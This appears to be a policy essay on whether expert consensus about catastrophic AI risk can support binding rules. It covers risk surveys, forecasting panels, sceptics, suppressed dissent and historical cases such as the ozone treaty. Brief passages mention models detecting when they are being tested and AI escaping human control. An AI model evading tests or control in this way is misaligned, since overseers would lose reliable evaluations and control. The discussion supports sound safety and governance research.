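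An experiment with AI models gives an extreme example of agreement without independent judgement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a survey question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models were probably trained on the same published polls. Human experts read those polls too, so their answers are not fully independent.

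### Surveys and forecasting panels

In a single-round survey, respondents aren't influenced by each other's answers, but the results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded. For the 2023 survey that is still cited most often, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied, according to its *FAQ*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For one version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher answers. AI has changed so much since 2023 that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

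Worried researchers may have been overrepresented in the AI Impacts survey because so few people replied. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the AI Impacts survey, but only 4% of those contacted replied.

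Self-selection can change the result a lot. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their median answer was around 50%.

Campaigners sometimes overstate the agreement in these results. In their treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues assert a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. They cite, among other figures, a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task, which means the other 62% saw a smaller chance. The figure shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that they agree on its size.

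Newer results come from a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

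| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will advance, and that part should shrink as 2030 approaches, though the rest may not. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one that large could occur.

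The same panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters, and 35% among the public. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of one by then. In the Delphi study, the average estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by 2030, even though a catastrophe there had to cause a million deaths, $100 billion in costs, or comparable intangible harm. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other is a mean, but it suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of experts and method.

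The wording of a question can change the answers even more. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Specialists may be harder to sway, but confusing questions can affect them too. *Introducing LEAP* corrects an earlier result from the expert panel. Members had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, giving an average of 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the text after readers objected.

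A record of accurate forecasts would help show whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted long-term risks to humanity. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of estimates, their predicted chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views on long-term dangers. The results therefore do not show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

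### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think these probabilities have no basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, is "not meaningful". In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they write that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of how often superintelligences have escaped human control. On this view, an expert who says 5% is expressing a feeling as a number, and averaging a thousand such numbers does not produce a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates.

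Others object to the attention these estimates receive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights.

AI Impacts accepts that researchers' guesses are probably unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. Second, every policy depends on a guess about the future, so a government that ignores the experts' guesses relies on someone else's. The first reason is convincing, but it supports only the claim that many researchers see a real danger. The second shows why a minister might want to know the numbers, but not that a law should depend on them.

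Casper and colleagues warn against setting the standard of evidence too high. They point out that evidence is easiest to gather on harms that are common and simple to measure, and that a good record can hide a new kind of failure. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions and exploded on its tenth, after the good record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. This is a reason not to be reassured by a lack of accidents, but it does not make anyone's estimate more accurate.

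The sceptics' argument also undermines confident reassurance, because if nobody can meaningfully put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the same is true of one in a million. Without a number, what a government should do depends on who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics' strongest objection is to writing a probability into law, because survey respondents' answers vary so much with the wording of the question.

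### What the Singapore Consensus covers

Experts who disagree about how likely the risks are can still agree on what to study. In May 2026, scientists at Singapore's second international meeting on AI safety updated a research agenda from the first meeting, held in April 2025. The new version, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, appeared in July. A steering committee that included Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao oversaw the work, and three lead writers coordinated the text. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

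The contributors agreed on priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. They made resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Their priorities include better ways to measure how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Some of the principles are ready to use, but those for groups of interacting agents need more research.

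The document describes itself as a consensus on research priorities, not a policy document. It calls in general terms for stronger standards and accountability, but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable or when governments should restrict AI. Its priorities include research into practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and clear red lines. The scientists therefore agreed that the limits need to be worked out, but a legislature cannot enforce that agreement.

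This modest scope helps explain why rival companies and countries could agree. According to the text, shared research priorities benefit everyone and cause little or no competitive disadvantage. A rule that stopped one company's next model would greatly disadvantage that company, so agreement on priorities is weak evidence that the same people would agree on a rule.

### Tests and thresholds

Bommasani argued in 2025 that several bodies summarised the evidence on AI, but that there was a "complete void" where one was needed to form a consensus. A summary can report that studies conflict, but to form a consensus, researchers have to meet, argue about why they conflict, and either agree or identify exactly what divides them. Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as a good summary whose writers already have enough to do, and he considers the AI summits too political. At the first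 summit, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity. At the 2025 summit, her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He wrote before the UN panel existed, and the Singapore meetings now produce a consensus on research priorities. "Complete void" is therefore too strong today, but it still roughly describes the two subjects Bommasani chose as test cases.

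His first test case is the choice of evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what those are. They would need to establish which tests measure what they are supposed to, which give consistent results, and what each costs to run. They might find that no existing test of biological danger is adequate, which would also be useful to know.

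Experts also disagree about which thresholds regulators should use. Training compute is easy to check, but experts dispute how well it indicates danger. Data on how people use a model after release would be a better guide but are hard to obtain. Bommasani suggests that a regulator could combine compute with test results, or base the threshold on the company instead of the model, as California partly does with its revenue test.

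Some AI researchers claim that AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others think it will be an important but otherwise normal technology. Bommasani argues that a field this divided can still reach useful agreement, since climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and opponents can agree on better measurements or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. This argument is more persuasive for evaluations than for thresholds. Two researchers who disagree about a test can run it on the same models and compare the results with what attackers manage to do in practice. A threshold also determines how many harmless models a law will burden to catch a dangerous one, and experiments cannot determine what number is acceptable.

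### Agreement firm enough for a rule

Agreement on present harms can already support binding rules. The Singapore Consensus, for example, says that the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and slow adoption. A legislature could require developers to filter such material out of training data without an estimate of the chance of extinction. The Delphi panel's agreement about responsibility also gives lawmakers some support for placing duties on developers. But that agreement is partly moral. Saeri and colleagues note that disputes about responsibility are largely about values, and more data would not settle them.

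The surveys support a weaker claim about future catastrophes, which is that many qualified people think the danger is too large to ignore. This is enough to justify rules that are worth having whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%, such as a duty to test models and report serious incidents.

This agreement is not enough for a rule that depends on a particular number. In the earlier example, a ban ended when 90% of a council put the chance of catastrophe below one in 100,000. A median estimate of 5% is 5,000 times that limit, but asking for the estimate as "1 in X" instead of a percentage changed the median in the 2023 survey by a factor of 750,000. If council members were even a fraction as sensitive to wording, whoever drafted the question could decide whether the ban ended.

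None of these panels and surveys measured whether experts agree on how much risk people should accept, so a legislature that sets a limit has to defend it as its own choice. Experts increasingly agree on remedies, but not completely. Lawmakers can require developers to use the best available tests, as the EU does, but developers and regulators will have to choose those tests until researchers agree on which are best.

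## Whether enforcing a consensus silences dissent

A legislature that relies on expert agreement needs to know that the experts would have spoken up if they disagreed. Critics of binding consensus argue that enforcement removes this assurance, because researchers who doubt a scientific finding may lose funding, jobs or permission to run experiments once a law rests on it. If they keep quiet as a result, lawmakers will see what looks like stronger agreement but learn less from it about whether the finding is correct.

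### Why agreement needs critics

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against silencing dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that the authorities suppress may be true, or may contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear it defended will hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill also wrote that complete freedom to contradict an opinion is "the very condition which justifies us in assuming its truth for purposes of action".

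Mill thought governments could act without certainty and could restrict actions more than speech. His argument is therefore compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but not with punishing people who argue that the ban is a mistake, because a government can be confident in a finding only if critics have been free to challenge it and have failed to refute it.

Being free to dissent achieves little if nobody listens. The American philosopher Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), set out four conditions under which criticism makes science more objective. Researchers need recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences. Their community has to respond to it, which sometimes means changing its mind. Both sides need some shared standards for judging it. Qualified people must also have roughly equal intellectual authority, so that a view does not win because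 its supporters are powerful.

A law that governs only conduct, as Raz thought legal duties do, can still fail Longino's conditions. The engineer in the earlier example can publish evidence that large models do not help attackers, but the panel may have no duty to answer her, and they may disagree about which test of a model's hacking ability is valid. A regulator will probably also give the panel's view more weight than hers simply because the law already relies on it.

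### What penalties do to the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a loss of dissent can matter. Say a minister thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false. Left to themselves, experts agree on such a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If they agree on this one, the minister should put its probability at

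(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Now the government begins to penalise dissent. Experts agree on 95% of true claims, but also on 80% of false ones. Their agreement should then move the minister only to

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 54%,

which is barely better than the toss of a coin.

An objection should lower the minister's belief in a claim to 20%, with or without the penalties. But objections have become rare. Experts used to object to four in five false claims and now object to one in five, so most of the damage comes from warnings the minister never hears.

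These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for AI. They also depend on the minister knowing about the penalties. A minister who did not know would still treat agreement as if it justified 80% confidence.

Employers, like governments, can penalise dissent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. While the practice lasted, outsiders had reason to discount any apparent agreement among former employees that the company was handling its risks well.

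### How a community can settle on the wrong answer

Scientists can also abandon a correct idea without any pressure, because they all trust the same evidence. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors thought bacteria caused stomach ulcers and others blamed acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived there. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory. In the 1980s the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall began to persuade them that it was right, and the two won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

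Greek authorities did punish one dissenter, John Lykoudis, a doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, by all accounts with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. They were enforcing a rule about medical practice, not belief, and such rules protect patients from many treatments that do not work. But a proper trial of his treatment might have exposed Palmer's error decades earlier.

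Zollman (2007), a philosopher of science, used computer simulations to study how communities make this kind of mistake. Each simulated scientist chooses between two treatments. The old one is known to succeed 50% of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random opinions, and in each round they run 1,000 trials of the treatment they prefer. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

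Communities in which everyone sees everyone's results settle on an answer quickly, but they are more often wrong. An unlucky run of results can persuade the whole group to abandon a new treatment that is actually better. After that nobody tries it, so no new data can correct the mistake. If the scientists are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and someone is likely to keep testing the new treatment until its advantage shows. Zollman concluded that a community can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about each other's experiments.

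That conclusion depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Large groups also had little to gain from the ring. When 100 scientists shared everything, they found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. When arranged in a ring, they always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

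The ring helps only where learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the options. Research on controlling superintelligence may fit that description, since no such system exists yet. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities the models resemble. They also think it would be odd to respond to scarce data by sharing less of it. A field could instead demand more data before it accepts a theory, or keep some stubborn people working on unpopular ones.

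In all the models they discuss, a community needs a period of diverse opinion before it settles. *Better than best* reports a similar result in a different kind of simulation, where agents search for good solutions to a complicated problem. Groups whose members always copy the best solution known so far can get stuck on a mediocre one.

Zollman's model matters for a ban on AI because it shows how an error can become permanent. No one in the model forbids doubt, but the scientists all stop using one option and so stop producing evidence about it. A ban on training would cut off evidence in the same way. The comparison has a serious limit, though, because a wrong choice in the model leads to only a few failed treatments. If one of the options could kill everyone who tried it, keeping a few stubborn researchers at work on it would be a poor way to learn.

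### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

The IPCC's sea-level forecasts show how disagreement can drop out of a negotiated text. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The top of that range was lower than the 88 centimetres in its 2001 report. Yet between the two reports scientists had become less sure that they could rule out a larger rise, because satellites and field teams had seen glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speed up in ways that no existing model could explain.

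Neither report's range allowed for a rapid loss of ice. In 2001 IPCC authors had agreed that a major loss from West Antarctica was very unlikely before 2100. By 2007 that agreement had broken down, and no new one had replaced it. The main range in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) assumed that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate. The report did mention that if the flow sped up in step with global temperature, it would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figure, but said that scientists understood the process too poorly to judge how likely this was.

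Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group responsible, and her colleagues called this argument misleading in a letter to *Science* (summarised in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). They pointed out that the IPCC had openly stated in its report that there was no consensus about fast ice loss. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore the qualifications, as people were already doing when they quoted the figure of 59 centimetres for sea-level rise.

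Both sides had a point, since the report gave the warning but its number didn't reflect it. A planner who built a sea wall from the table alone would have missed the warning. Some people did take it into account, including British government advisers, who combined the IPCC's range with its estimate for faster ice flow when they checked their own worst case in 2009.

The IPCC's authors do not seem to have silenced anyone. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with people involved and blames the missing estimate on new data and on how the IPCC had divided its authors into teams. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to agree. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), by Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, also finds no misconduct, but argues that the IPCC's authors should have published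 the full range of plausible outcomes.

Informal pressure is harder to detect. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, recalled a colleague's 1978 warning that West Antarctic ice could disintegrate. He wrote that researchers who called the warning alarmist were treated as more authoritative, and that those who played down the danger seemed to him to do better at winning grants. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that pressure to conform can lead experts to understate a danger as well as overstate it.

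Later studies give some support to the charge of excessive caution. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) collected 74 studies and found that their upper estimates were generally higher than the IPCC's. It suggests that groups seeking consensus may favour conservative answers, though the gap could also arise because the IPCC and the studies define an upper estimate differently.

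The IPCC has since found a better way to report such a dispute. Its 2021 report gives two ranges for future sea-level rise, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The first covers processes that scientists understand well enough to project with medium confidence. The second, labelled low confidence, also includes disputed processes such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. According to the report, these could add more than a metre by 2100 if emissions are high.

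The same omission would matter more in a binding rule. If a treaty based its limits only on findings that every expert on a panel accepted, it would leave out the extreme risks of AI, which are the most disputed.

### Doubt for sale

Companies have also paid for dissent. In 1969, when the evidence that smoking kills was already strong, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." Fossil fuel companies later funded attacks on climate science. Casper and colleagues describe a common "Deny and Delay Playbook", which opponents of regulation also used in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer.

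They see signs of it in AI. They note that most computer science professors have at some point taken money from or worked for large technology companies. They also criticise a 2024 article, which Bommasani co-wrote, that asked for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI policies. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Its authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. These ties don't make the argument wrong, since people with no stake in the industry also ask for strong evidence, but the article should have disclosed them.

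Paid dissent makes disagreement weaker evidence, whereas penalties for dissent weaken agreement. In the example of the minister, suppose that industry money halves how often experts appear to agree, from 80% to 40% for true claims and from 20% to 10% for false ones. Agreement would still justify 80% confidence. Disagreement should lower the minister's belief to 40% rather than 20%, because it has become common even when a claim is true. A minister who did not know about the money would be too quick to dismiss the claim.

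If harmful dissent were easy to recognise, lawmakers could discount it and protect the rest. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015. In their view, dissent from a claim harms science when four things are true together:

- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards;
- it guards against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public;
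- the two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

They argue that attacks on climate research often met this test. Scientists had to spend time answering pointless objections, and some became afraid to study certain topics or state their conclusions firmly. This kind of dissent can therefore silence people too.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found criteria that reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Scientists often disagree about the standards, and judging which consequences are severe involves values. Any attempt to single out harmful dissent could therefore also catch useful dissent. They would rather scientists earn the public's trust and politicians argue openly about values, which are often the real source of policy disputes.

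Their objection is especially strong for AI. A company scientist who called fears of losing control exaggerated could easily meet three of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, because a mistake would have severe consequences, the company would gain from delay, and the public would bear most of the danger. The remaining condition is whether the research broke established standards, and the field has few. Until researchers agree on which tests of a model are valid, an official who applied this rule would mostly be discounting dissenters for where they worked. Publishing who paid for the research is safer, because readers can still judge the argument for themselves.

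### A law that protected minority science

A binding law can require governments to respect science without requiring them to side with the majority of scientists. The World Trade Organization's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health requires members to base restrictions on a risk assessment. In the 1990s the United States and Canada used it to challenge a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Most experts thought the meat was safe if farmers used the hormones properly.

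In January 1998 the organisation's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion. It could present both the mainstream view and the views of scientists who disagreed. The judges wrote that responsible governments usually follow the mainstream view but may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources".

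The Europeans lost anyway, because their studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but not that the residues in treated beef did. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women about 110,000 would develop breast cancer, and that one of these cases would come from hormones in meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of such residues. A minority view could support a ban, but only if it was based on relevant research.

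The ruling gave individual scientists no rights, but it meant that a dissenter's work could decide whether a law was valid, which is a strong form of the response to criticism that Longino asks for. It also placed a sensible burden on the judges, who had to decide only whether the research was serious and relevant to the measure, not who was right. A treaty on AI could use the same standard to let a member restrict a model that most experts considered safe. The standard would be harder to defend as grounds for permitting a model that most experts considered dangerous, because other countries would share the risk.

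### Limits on research in the draft treaty

The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict dissenters more. Besides limiting training, it would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

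These limits could prevent people from testing the treaty's premise. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest problems in controlling AI will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A critic who thinks control will get easier as models improve would have to train more capable models to prove it, which the treaty forbids. The parties will also be less willing to allow such an experiment the more firmly they believe the premise.

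Scher and colleagues have a good answer for the largest experiments, because running them might cause the catastrophe. The answer is weaker for research at a modest scale. Developers could still use existing models, so critics could study how those models reach their decisions. Critics could also train a series of models below the upper limit, if both American and Chinese inspectors approved, and see whether larger ones were easier or harder to control. Such research would not settle what happens with superintelligence, but it could weaken or strengthen the case for the ban.

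Research on algorithms would cause the most trouble. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers taught them to follow instructions, which made them both easier to control and more useful. An inspector reviewing a similar idea would have to decide whether it was safety research or a forbidden advance. Under a treaty based on the view that wrongly allowing an advance could be fatal, the cautious choice would be to forbid it.

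Losing experiments to the treaty's limits would make later expert agreement weaker evidence. Suppose that true and false claims are equally common, and that experts agree on 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Their agreement then justifies 80% confidence in a claim. If the limits stopped enough experiments that experts agreed on 40% of false claims, their agreement would justify only about 67% confidence, even though nobody had punished an opinion. If the treaty's parties later asked experts whether the danger remained, they would have to take into account the experiments that their own rules had prevented.

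### Safeguards for dissent

Publishing minority opinions is the easiest way to protect dissent. Since 2002, EU law has required the European Food Safety Authority to include any minority opinion when it publishes an opinion from one of its scientific panels. The EU's panel on AI could adopt the same rule. A regulator can learn much more from a signed dissent with reasons than from a count of votes, and other scientists can check the reasons. But dissenters have to sign their names, so junior researchers and people who depend on government grants are the most likely to stay silent, while a scientist with a wealthy sponsor risks little.

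Anonymous polls help experts who cannot safely sign a public dissent. A panel could hold a secret vote before its public one, and a large gap between the two would suggest that members felt pressure to conform. Survey researchers also have a method for sensitive questions that prevents even the people running the poll from learning who has doubts. Each expert privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" to the question "Do you doubt the official finding?", whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Because any "yes" could be due to the coin, it does not show that a particular expert has doubts. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from the experts who got heads and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the experts have doubts.

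The method needs a large group. With 2,000 respondents, the estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but with a panel of 40 the margin would be about 28 points, which is nearly useless. Anonymous answers also come without arguments to examine, and they hide conflicts of interest. Polls can show that dissent exists, but someone must then judge whether it is sound.

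Neither measure helps a critic who cannot gather evidence, so a ban also needs an exemption for research. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in almost every country but lets each member hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. The draft AI treaty also allows exemptions, but the United States or China could veto any of them. A dissenter would have a fairer chance if independent scientists had to judge each proposal by its risk, decide by a deadline, and publish their reasons for any refusal.

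Exemptions invite abuse. Japan kept killing whales in the Antarctic for years under a treaty clause that allows whaling for science, until the International Court of Justice found in 2014 that its programme did not qualify. An AI company would have a much larger incentive to describe its next product as an experiment. Requiring researchers to publish their results and forbidding them to sell the models would remove much of the temptation, but would not deter a government that wanted a secret military lead.

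Whistleblower protections so far mostly help people who think AI is more dangerous than their employer admits. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report a catastrophic risk. The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers to reveal forbidden work. Neither would do much to help a government scientist who concludes that a restriction is stricter than the evidence supports and fears losing her job if she says so.

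Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who think an official position is too strict or too lenient can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency has to review it and reply, and its rules forbid retaliation. An agency that enforced an AI ban could offer the same procedure to its staff and to members of its scientific panels. Dissenters would still need evidence to win, so the procedure would help most in a country that also let them run the experiments to get it.

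## Whether binding scientific rules have been revised when the evidence changed

Governments have written scientific findings into binding rules for decades, so there is some record of what they do when the findings change. Four well-documented cases are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the American rules on recombinant DNA, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the 14-day limit on embryo research. Governments tightened the ozone rules repeatedly, and an American agency relaxed the DNA rules within a few years. The whaling ban remains in place although scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, and national laws on embryo research have mostly not changed although scientists relaxed their own guidelines.

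### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone over Antarctica but had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. Measurements from research aircraft over the following weeks removed most of the doubt.

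The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, because its negotiators expected the science to change. At least a year before each reassessment, the parties convene panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts, which must report within a year. The panels cannot change a limit, but the parties must base any change on the assessments.

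The parties can use a procedure called an adjustment to change the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. They must receive the proposal six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting support it. The new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

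The parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFCs twice in quick succession. Take an industrialised country that consumed 100,000 tonnes of them in 1986, the year that serves as the baseline. Its limit in later years, in tonnes, depended on which version of the rule was in force:

| Version of the rule | 1996 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol, 1987 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
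| London adjustment, 1990 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, 1992 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. Five years later they agreed to end it by 1996, except for uses they accepted as essential, such as asthma inhalers. The parties agreed the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 bound all parties from 22 September 1993.

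Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment adopted at the London meeting took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments adopted there. In 2016 the parties amended the protocol to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

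The parties can also correct the scientific numbers in the rules. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of a standard CFC. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, lowered the figure for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. The change had little practical effect, because each country's limit was a percentage of its own past use, measured with the same figure. But it meant scientists could correct an estimate without reopening the argument about how fast to phase the chemical out.

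Governments moved so fast partly because of the evidence and partly because, by the time the parties voted to tighten the rules, many of those who might have resisted had a reason to agree. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Developing countries got ten more years to comply with the London cuts, and a fund paid their agreed extra costs.

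The protocol provides much weaker evidence about whether binding rules can be loosened. In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to slightly expand the uses of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a milder group of ozone-depleting chemicals, permitted after their general phase-out, including making rocket engines and treating burns. The procedure can therefore loosen rules as well as tighten them, but no assessment has ever concluded that CFCs were harmless, and nobody knows whether the parties would have raised the limits if one had.

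### Recombinant DNA

The United States loosened its rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might infect people. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

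In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed that the bulk of recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, disagreed. He had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause but argued at Asilomar for ending it.

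The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed facility. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, and the main penalty was losing it. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Private companies could legally ignore the guidelines, although many said they would follow them. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that also covered companies in the city.

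An NIH advisory committee could recommend changes to the rules at any time, and the agency's director decided on them after public comment. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears in a sealed facility. They inserted the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Some critics replied that the viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected it in certain other forms, but most specialists found the results reassuring.

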